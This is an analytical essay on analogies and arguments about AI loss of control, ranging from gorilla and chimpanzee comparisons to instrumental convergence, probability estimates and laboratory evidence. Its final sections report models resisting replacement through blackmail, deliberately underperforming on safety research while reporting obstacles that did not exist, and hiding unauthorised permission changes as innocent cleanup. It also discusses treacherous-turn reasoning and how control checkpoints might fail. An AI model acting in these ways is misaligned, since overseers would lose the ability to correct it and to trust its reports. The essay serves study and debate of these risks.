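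Intelligence alone did not give humans their power over gorillas. People with brains like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, but for nearly all of that time they did not threaten gorillas as a species. They became a threat after they had accumulated knowledge over many generations, multiplied, and invented guns and chainsaws. A single very intelligent machine could therefore be less dangerous than the comparison suggests, but AI systems might not need long to acquire the other advantages, because they learn from the knowledge people have already accumulated and their owners can run many copies at once.

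### Chimpanzees or golden retrievers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, once likened training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when small, but it could tear off somebody's face when it grows up, however well its owners treat it. She could have picked a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy but which hardly ever attacks them. The conclusion depends on the choice of animal, and the analogy gives no reason to think that AI is more like a lion or a chimpanzee than a retriever.

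Critics of AI-risk analogies think that most of them give listeners what seems to be a model of how AI will behave, although the speaker hasn't offered one. When somebody compares AI to aliens, for example, listeners may picture beings that share no history or concepts with people and want to exterminate them. Nobody has argued for any of those features, and the first two look doubtful for systems that learn from human writing. On this view, Cotra's chimpanzee analogy shows that careful upbringing could fail with AI but gives no reason to expect that it will.

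Defenders of the chimpanzee comparison point out that the retriever is an even more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, each over many generations. The critics answer that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas AI developers select for it throughout training. Each side can find some respect in which its own animal fits better, so the argument makes no progress until they discuss how training works.

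The comparison between AI training and human evolution is also disputed. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, argues that training could likewise produce systems with aims that nobody intended. Quintin Pope, a more optimistic AI researcher, objects that this compares earlier people with modern ones, who grew up in the modern world and learned from it. He argues that their behaviour therefore doesn't show what happens when a system trained in one environment moves to another, and that learning within a single lifetime is a better parallel for AI training. Contraception still shows that a selection process can produce minds that don't pursue what it selected for.

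People who defend analogies reply that a comparison can fairly be used to make one specific point. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to vibrating strings, and the comparison is still sound even though nobody can pluck a field. On this view, "AI is like aliens" is neither true nor false until the speaker says how the two are alike, such as "we may not understand how it reasons". Other people can then dispute that specific claim.

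They also doubt that anybody can discuss a machine that doesn't exist yet without comparing it to things that do. For example, a critic may predict that AI systems will grow up inside human society, take on human roles and become people's companions, which sounds reassuring largely because it brings children to mind. Familiar comparisons may even be more misleading than strange ones. Everybody knows that aliens are unknown, but a person who assumes that future systems will behave like today's chatbots may not notice the assumption.

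A careful comparison can do what its defenders claim, but the critics are right that people who make comparisons in public often don't say in what respect the two things are alike, so the audience fills in the similarities. One sensible suggestion is that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a rival one and explain why the first fits better.

### A different policy for each comparison

The choice of comparison also affects what people think governments should do. Seven comparisons common in discussions of AI suggest quite different policies.

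| AI is like | The likeness | The policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | A powerful mind unlike our own | Limit contact until people understand it |
| The brain | Networks of simple units that learn | Study how the networks work inside |
| The neocortex (the outer brain, used in planning) | An added layer that serves its owner's aims | Give everyone an AI loyal to them |
| Climate change | Restraint costs one country and benefits all | Agree on international limits |
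| Electricity | Useful in every industry, and sold as a service | Widen access and regulate suppliers |
| The Industrial Revolution | Machines take over human work | Protect wages and share the gains |
| Nuclear fission | A possible chain reaction that depends on scarce materials | Inspect and restrict the supply of chips |

Comparing AI to electricity makes strict limits on access seem perverse, while comparing it to nuclear fission makes wide access seem reckless. Each comparison is partly right, since AI is useful in most industries and a few companies control the supply of the best chips. But electricity has no goals, and uranium can't be used for everyday tasks such as tutoring, so neither comparison is enough to decide policy by itself.

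The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected many more in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI review that lists 55 analogies and notes what each brings to policymakers' attention. Calling AI a tool raises questions of reliability and engineering, calling it an alien raises the possibility of deception, and calling it a strategic asset like nuclear weapons raises the prospect of a race between states. Maas doesn't recommend any of them. He thinks people can't avoid analogies, but that choosing one makes the others harder to see, and a poor one can lead to ineffective or dangerous laws once it becomes established.

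Maas also gives cases in which the choice of analogy seems to have mattered. The American military came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. He says this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. The Rockefeller Foundation gives an older example. In 1965, President Johnson's advisers argued over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea. Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, was a standard argument for fighting early, while the comparison with Korea suggested that China might join the war.

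It is hard to tell from such histories whether a comparison caused the policy it accompanied, because people choose comparisons that suit what they already want. For example, an army that hoped for a larger role online had good reason to call the internet a domain of war.

### Whether comparisons change opinion

An experiment can separate the effect of a metaphor from the wishes of the person who chose it. Maas cites one from 2011 in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others read about it as a "virus". The "beast" group tended to recommend law-and-order measures, while the "virus" group put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. Most of the "virus" group still preferred law and order, but by a smaller majority than the "beast" group.

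Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on the comparisons in this debate. It would give one group the nuclear comparison, another the pandemic, a third the gorillas and a fourth the same argument in plain terms, then measure each group's concern about losing control of AI. Research on AI metaphors has grown quickly, and Making Science Public (2025), a blog about the language of science, counted dozens of new papers in little more than a year. But much of this work catalogues the metaphors that people already use. For example, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee, Rapuano and colleagues, 2025) collected metaphors from the public to find out what people think of AI, not whether a metaphor changes their minds.

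The FrameWorks Institute has tested metaphors for AI in a randomized experiment, but those metaphors were about bias. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes surveys of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. In the first survey, 1,557 people were randomly assigned to read one of six short messages or none. Some messages described AI as amplifying society's biases, and others described it as breaking data into shreds and taping them back together. Participants then rated policies such as requiring federal approval of the data that companies use to train AI. A metaphor that affected those ratings might not affect whether people fear losing control of a machine.

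The closest test of how wording affects views on controlling AI is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks" rather than that it processes data, changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and analysed 815 responses. Of these people, 718 read seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems, in a version that either used human terms or avoided them. All of them answered questions before and after reading, including whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI off.

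Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control, and were inconclusive on the other. For chatbots alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. The experiment measured only the immediate effect of one reading, so years of hearing that machines think and decide might still change people's views.

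The other 97 people read excerpts about the dangers of AI, including one that suggested AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they viewed AI's impact on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and about 37 for the second. A Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect, so it shows how strong the evidence for a change is. Even a tiny change can produce a large factor if nearly everyone shares it. The result on societal impact is more reliable because participants answered the same question before and after the reading, while the questions about testing were different afterwards. The result on loss of control was inconclusive. Nobody can tell how much the nuclear comparison contributed, because participants also read about Hinton's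 warnings and an AI model that resorted to blackmail in a test.

A text's claims about AI seem to affect opinion more than whether it describes AI in human terms. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested 2,142 Americans and found that a favourable account of AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. That account gave people reasons as well as a tone. A vivid comparison also provides some of both, so the existing experiments can't show how much the asteroid, virus and gorilla comparisons have influenced public opinion.

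### What a comparison can prove

A good comparison can expose an inconsistency. Someone who would pay to track an asteroid with a 3% chance of impact, and who also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, needs a reason for spending nothing on AI. They may have one, such as a belief that no useful work is possible yet, but they have to state it once the comparison is made. A comparison can also reveal a possibility people have overlooked. A person might assume that machines would have to hate us to take control from us, until they consider that humans control the fate of gorillas without hating them.

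The comparison with a more intelligent species can't supply a probability. Estimating one from past cases requires counting all the relevant cases, including those that ended well. This is possible for pandemics, at least roughly. There are no direct cases of superhuman AI, so any estimate has to come from similar cases, and the result depends on which ones are included. If only the great apes that now live alongside humans are counted, the less intelligent species nearly always ends up in danger. But rats, crows and dogs also live alongside a more intelligent species, and all of them are thriving.

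## The argument from superhuman ability to loss of control

People who fear losing control of AI also have an argument that does without comparisons. Writers arrange it in different ways, but most versions contain these premises:

1. Developers will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Training does not reliably settle which goals those systems pursue.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so capable systems will tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown, whatever else they are after.
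4. If such systems came into conflict with people, they could win.
5. People might never get control back.

The argument doesn't require AI to hate people, be conscious or improve suddenly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes Good's intelligence explosion as a step in its version, but AI that improved slowly could satisfy every premise on the list. A sudden leap in ability would mainly leave people less time to notice trouble and less chance of winning a conflict.

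### Why a machine would avoid shutdown

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. These include staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming more capable and preventing anyone from changing the final goal.

Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose its only aim is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 2% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, it succeeds 98% of the time. Suppose it can also disable the switch, but doing so causes a delay that ruins the coffee 0.5% of the time. Disabling the switch raises its success rate to 99.5%, so a robot that picks the plan most likely to deliver the coffee will disable it. It does this without any fear of dying, and the calculation would be the same if it were delivering medicine.

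But if the robot's owners have a 5% chance of catching it at the switch and scrapping it, disabling the switch lowers its success rate to about 94.5%, and leaving the switch alone is the better plan. A weak system might therefore cooperate for the same reason that a strong one would resist: it is choosing the plan most likely to succeed. Years of good behaviour from weak systems would then be poor evidence about strong ones. Bostrom calls the change from cooperation to resistance the "treacherous turn".

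The robot also has to know that it has an off switch and be able to reach it. The chess program Stockfish plays better than any person, but it can't stop anyone from closing the program because its only options are chess moves. Carlsmith limits the argument to systems that are not only highly capable but also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power.

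Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it makes no difference whether the chess program Stockfish really "wants" to win. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* answers that it does, because a machine that wants things will behave differently from one that doesn't, and that much of the book's argument makes sense only if machines become conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about chess, since anyone can predict that Stockfish will protect its queen without deciding whether it wants to. The essay has a better case outside chess, because skill at a game gives no reason to expect a program to plan for its own survival. But Stockfish makes no such plans because it can choose only chess moves and knows nothing about its own situation, and developers could remove both limits without making it conscious.

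Designers could also change the robot's aim. Russell proposes machines that are unsure what people want and treat an attempt to switch them off as information about it. Suppose such a machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), and doing nothing is worth 0. If the owner knows whether the plan is good, letting the owner decide is worth 6 on average, because the owner stops the plan only when it is bad. The machine therefore has a reason to keep its off switch. That reason weakens as the machine grows surer of what the owner wants, or less sure that the owner will judge well. Nobody has shown how to train today's most capable models to reason this way reliably.

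### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker and LeCun think that people who expect a takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They say humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank, and AI systems did not. In a 2022 exchange, Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he had missed instrumental convergence, and they were right. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no drive to dominate, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. Clark writes in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that instrumental convergence "only requires competence aimed at a goal".

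LeCun gave a better answer in 2019, when Russell put the coffee example to him. He replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would hardly be foolish enough to give it a crude objective and no safeguards. He thus accepts that a badly chosen goal could lead to resistance, and the dispute is then whether developers can choose goals well. LeCun favours machines whose designers write objectives and limits directly into them. But the most capable systems are trained, so their developers can't write goals in directly.

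Pinker's recent attacks are mostly on scenarios. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most of them "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published in November, opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In that ending, a superintelligence covers the prairies with factories, finds that people are in the way, and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in mid-2030.

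A detailed story is always less likely than the general claim it illustrates, because any detail could be wrong. Pinker could be right about the factories and the drones, and all five premises could still be true. But it is reasonable for him to ask for such stories, because it is hard to judge whether machines could defeat people without an account of how they would do it.

He also accepts more of the danger than his tone suggests. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the September letter, says he admits underestimating how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents. He wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control, much of which would also help against loss of control.

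### What training settles

Russell illustrates the trouble with goals through the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for, with everything he touched turning to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Modern AI adds another difficulty because developers reward behaviour instead of stating a goal, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company trains a system to write software and rewards it whenever its code passes certain tests. "Write code that works" and "make the tests pass" earn the same reward nearly every time, so the training can't separate them. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the system gets a chance to edit the tests.

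Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everybody. Pinker has similarly argued that a machine brilliant enough to take over the world would surely understand what its owners meant. Current chatbots support the point about understanding, since one asked for more paperclips does not suggest melting down the neighbours' cars. But a system could understand what people want without caring about it, just as a student can know what a teacher hopes the class will learn and care only about the grade.

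Developers may not need perfection, though. Parents don't give their children exactly the values they intended, and a system that roughly shared its makers' aims and accepted correction might be safe enough. But developers would have to notice the faults that matter, and the system would have to let them make repairs. If a system hid a fault because correction would interfere with its goal, good training results would no longer be reliable evidence of safety. Researchers have begun to test existing models for such behaviour.

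### How far machines could surpass people

Pinker also doubts that intelligence is a quantity that engineers can keep increasing. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He also recalled a 2017 spoof paper "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and a snake is longer than a person but thinner, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

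Alexander's reply refutes the claim that "more intelligent than people" means nothing, but not Pinker's point about knowledge. However clever a system was, it would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial, and a test score doesn't measure how much a system could achieve outside the test.

*The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI won't stop at the human level. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days, without seeing any human games. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human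 brain.

Go is a favourable example, because a program can play millions of games against itself at no risk to anyone. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road kill people. They also think people are already close to the limit of what is possible in some important tasks, and predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

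*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, compares putting the ceiling on ability at the human level to mistaking the speed of the fastest human runner for the speed of light. Every generation of forecasters has exceeded what the previous generation thought was the limit. The group is right that nobody has given a good reason to put the ceiling exactly at the human level. But a ceiling slightly above that would give a machine only a small advantage, and the group concedes that forecasting may not have much room to improve.

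In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether AI could quickly improve itself far beyond human ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) ranks his arguments among the strongest against the idea. Thorstad points out that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in ability.

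The usual reply is that better AI would supply more and faster researchers. Whether progress speeds up or slows then depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI ability doubles the speed of AI research, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the one before, the next two take 18 and then 27 months, and progress slows. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the next two take nine and then just under seven months, and progress speeds up until it meets some other limit.

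Nobody knows which pattern AI research will follow. Rendall and his co-authors think that the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of the faster pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in August 2026 that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, based on early evidence from two case studies. Both claims could be true, because writing code and choosing what to investigate are different parts of the job.

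### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument focuses on the wrong quantity. They write that "what is at stake is power—the ability to modify one's environment". They would limit the power of AI systems with methods engineers already use: auditing each system before release and at intervals afterwards, monitoring it in use and calling in a person when it behaves unexpectedly, and giving each program access only to what its task requires. They don't oppose alignment, but they don't expect it to stop misuse, because a criminal can split a harmful task into requests that look innocent.

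The AI Futures Project disputes six of their claims:

| Subject | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Important users will take decades to adopt advanced AI, mainly for safety reasons | The boldest users set the pace |
| Speed of progress | Learning in the real world is slow because mistakes are costly | Future systems may learn from far fewer examples |
| Limits of ability | In some important tasks, people are already near the limit | Nothing fixes the limit at the human level |
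| Control | Auditing, monitoring and similar measures can keep risks low | These work only while AI remains near the human level |
| Speculative risks | Nobody can ground the probabilities well enough to base policy on them | Uncertainty is no reason to act as if a risk were zero |
| Distant risks | People can prepare for the next stage once they have reached this one | Preparation may take decades, so it should start early |

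The disagreement about control matters most to this argument. The AI Futures Project would use auditing and monitoring to buy time, but it compares relying on them against a superintelligence to relying on a good password against the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security but still worry that their employees might work for the enemy. In the comparison, the equivalent worry about an AI is whether it is aligned.

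For systems like today's, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument, because a safeguard doesn't have to be more intelligent than the system it restrains. But people give up limits on a system's power when they benefit from doing so, and an assistant that can read email, spend money and run code is more valuable than one that can't. Systems may also gain power that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

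The two sides also disagree about how careful people will be. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more ambitious tool, for detecting sepsis in hospital patients, missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project responds with surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion and still make the decision, so the surveys are better evidence of enthusiasm than of loss of control. On the other hand, hospitals' caution won't help much if the danger arises inside AI companies, which use their newest models straight away.

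Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show its true probability to be zero. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose roughly 2% chance of hitting Earth disappeared with better measurements. They contrast such risks with nuclear war, where more observation would not settle the matter. The AI Futures Project argues that the difference is less sharp. It cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. It also recalls that in early 2020 many people dismissed the danger of a COVID-19 pandemic because it rested on unproven assumptions.

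Both sides are partly right. If the danger depends on an assumption that research could test, governments should fund that research before most other things. In the meantime, they can't treat the assumption as false.

### People as the real danger

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a popular argument from human frailty, according to which AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings such as greed, carelessness and bad judgement. On this view, correcting those failings would remove the threat, and because societies have good reason to correct them anyway, they needn't spend much on the special problem of an AI takeover.

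One reply is that people may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter. Another is that several research groups might each behave sensibly and still produce results that become dangerous when combined. A defender could call that a failure to coordinate, and so a human failing, but if every disaster counts as a human failing, the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. It may also be impossible to make people careful enough.

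The argument is strongest as advice about where to begin, since governments know much more about restraining reckless companies than about restraining machines. But even careful, honest developers can't correct a system if they lack a technique for telling what goal it has learned.

### Chances to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that humanity will pass many checkpoints on the way to disaster and can stop at any of them. People can decline to build a superintelligence. If they build one, they can control the energy and chips it needs, avoid a fully automated economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down. Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he was warning of existential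 risk, though mainly from misuse.

Rendall and his co-authors have little faith in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in so many places that nobody could be sure of having switched it off. They have more faith in the checkpoint before it exists, but that one works only if people recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. No leading laboratory joined the pause called for in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, which employs one of the paper's seven authors. Rendall and his co-authors add that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to cut corners on safety.

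This reply to the later checkpoints is too quick. Its conclusion that people would lose rests on defining a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, but the first systems to escape control might be much weaker than that. They might, for example, be better than people at writing software but poor at running a power station or keeping a secret. The later checkpoints could work against such systems, and people would learn from each success. The checkpoints are worth much less if AI passes quickly from that stage to full superintelligence, so their value depends heavily on whether Thorstad is right.

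They also bear on whether a loss of control would be permanent. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because it would need people to supply its chips and electricity. That dependence would give humans leverage, but only until the economy was fully automated. In the meantime, a system might keep people alive and working but unable to switch it off, so humanity could survive without ever regaining control.

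### Putting numbers on the steps

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had come true. The other two columns of the table differ from his only in the figures for how hard alignment is and how likely the systems are to prevail.

| Step, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Two inputs raised | Two inputs lowered |
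|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 10% |
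| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 20.6% | 0.3% |

The two changed columns differ by a factor of 64, although four of the six steps are the same in both. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker has called such probabilities "moods with decimal points", which fairly describes the 5.1%. The table is more useful for finding where people disagree, since two people who arrive at 0.3% and 20.6% can stop arguing about incentives and discuss training.

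Critics of such chains think they bias the answer downward, partly because people tend to estimate each step as if they had learned nothing from the earlier ones. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, two later steps each have a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 25%. But the steps tend to happen together, so the right answer is 41%, the average of 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Carlsmith's method allows for this because he makes each estimate conditional on the steps before it. But people may find it hard to imagine having been wrong about four things in a row and then judge the fifth afresh.

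### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They describe four ways in which one or the other could fail, and humanity dies out only if none of the four happens. AI research might hit a technical barrier, or humanity might ban the research that leads to dangerous systems. Powerful AI might have goals that lead it to spare us, or people might be able to reliably detect and disable AI that has dangerous goals.

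Suppose each of the four stories has a 50% chance of saving us, given that the ones before it have failed. The probability of destruction is then about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. To bring the risk below 1%, each would need a chance of more than 68%. This calculation is a useful challenge to people who feel sure that things will turn out well but haven't decided why. A lasting ban looks difficult while companies and countries compete, and reliable oversight looks difficult if the systems can deceive their overseers.

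The method is more similar to Carlsmith's than it appears. Each of his steps could turn out false, and each way that happens is a survival story, so both methods multiply the chances that each survival story fails. Readers who work through Carlsmith's list may underestimate the risk because they forget other routes to disaster, while those who count survival stories may overestimate it because they forget other ways to be safe. For example, powerful systems might gain more by trading with people than by fighting them.

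### The near-certain version

Most people who defend the argument think its premises are likely enough to be alarming. Alexander, for example, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. MIRI goes much further, believing that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding.

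MIRI's claim assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. Dropping his first two steps, about whether people can and will build such systems, raises his figure to about 10%. Putting each of the other four steps at 95% would give 81%. The comparison with MIRI's claim is still rough, because Carlsmith's steps also cover systems weaker than a superintelligence.

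Most of the gap comes from the premises about training and about who would win. MIRI thinks a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethal. More moderate writers give more weight to partial success, in which a system has roughly decent aims or people keep it under control long enough to learn how to do better. In the *AI 2027* ending where humanity survives, a mediocre control system is part of the reason. MIRI considers partial success less likely because it expects AI to pass through the human level quickly.

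MIRI's expectation that AI will pass quickly through the human level relies on games such as Go, where the result is clear as soon as the game ends. Results in research and politics are rarely so quick or clear, so AI may stay near the human level for longer than MIRI expects. MIRI's confidence about a superintelligence's goals is also hard to justify, since nobody has trained one and observed what it pursues. Lowering only the figure for training, from 95% to 10%, reduces the combined figure from 81% to about 9%.

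## What laboratory tests and real incidents show

Some AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence have already disobeyed people in tests and on the open internet. To support the full argument for loss of control, such cases would have to show four things:

- AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
- They resist people who try to correct or stop them.
- They can do serious harm.
- People can't regain control afterwards.

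A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A chatbot that flatters its users has learned an aim its makers didn't want, but anyone can close the chat. A factory robot that crushes a worker does serious harm without resisting anyone. The fourth condition separates loss of control from an ordinary accident. It is also the hardest to test, because no laboratory can responsibly stage a disaster that people can't undo.

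### Staged tests

The blackmail story that Hou and colleagues showed to some of their participants comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model has orders to promote American competitiveness, but the firm is about to change direction. The model learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and that he will shut it down that afternoon and replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

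According to the passages that Hou and colleagues reprinted, models from every major developer in the study did something of this kind at least sometimes. Their actions included corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, steps that could have killed someone. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

The test is fairly good evidence about whether models resist being replaced, since nobody told them to. It is weaker evidence about whether they develop unintended goals, because the researchers wrote the goal into the instructions and left the models few ways to pursue it besides blackmail. In one comparison, telling the model not to use personal information as leverage cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, a large improvement but still a high rate for something it was directly told not to do.

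The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Models may therefore behave worse when they think nobody is testing them, but because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, something else about the 55% group could explain part of the difference.

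By 2026 researchers were catching models hiding what they had done. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes early versions of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release. In one case the model gave itself a permission it wasn't supposed to have, removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words labelled the same step "cleanup to avoid detection". In another test the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it wasn't meant to read, and gave a slightly vague answer to avoid suspicion. Anthropic called such cover-ups extremely rare, and was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal of its own.

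In November 2026, OpenAI reported that when researchers gave safety research to Astra, then a recent flagship model, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The blogger thezvi quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The researchers built pairs of otherwise matched coding tasks, presenting one of each pair as safety research and the other as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety version and about 16% on the capability version. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the sessions before these tests, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't flag the problem.

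If capable models deliberately did poor work on safety tasks, they could weaken the research meant to correct their successors. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, said there was no evidence of a strategy. He suggested that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. His explanation is plausible, since safety tasks often look dubious because they involve deception, sabotage and escape. Even if he is right, the poor work would slow safety research.

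### The ape-language comparison

In the 1970s, researchers taught sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some people concluded that she had invented a compound word. Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim to test such claims, later reviewed videotapes of Nim and concluded that he was mostly copying his teachers.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, risks repeating the mistakes of earlier ape research. They say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and wants research on scheming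 to continue with more rigour.

The blackmail test is vulnerable on the first point. When Washoe signed "water bird" at a swan, she may have been naming two things she saw, the water and the bird. Similarly, a model that reads about an affair, a deadline and a machine with access to email may be continuing the story as a thriller would. A rate of 96% doesn't show whether the model was protecting itself or playing a part, so it doesn't support Anthropic's description of the behaviour as "deliberate strategic reasoning".

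Defenders of staged tests can compare them to crash tests, which are artificial but still show what happens in a collision, though not how often collisions occur. They can also argue that a blackmail threat harms the executive who receives it even if the model was only playing a part. This argument is right about the harm, but why the model made the threat still matters for predicting what it will do elsewhere. A model that behaves badly only when given a villain's script is much less worrying than one that protects itself in any setting.

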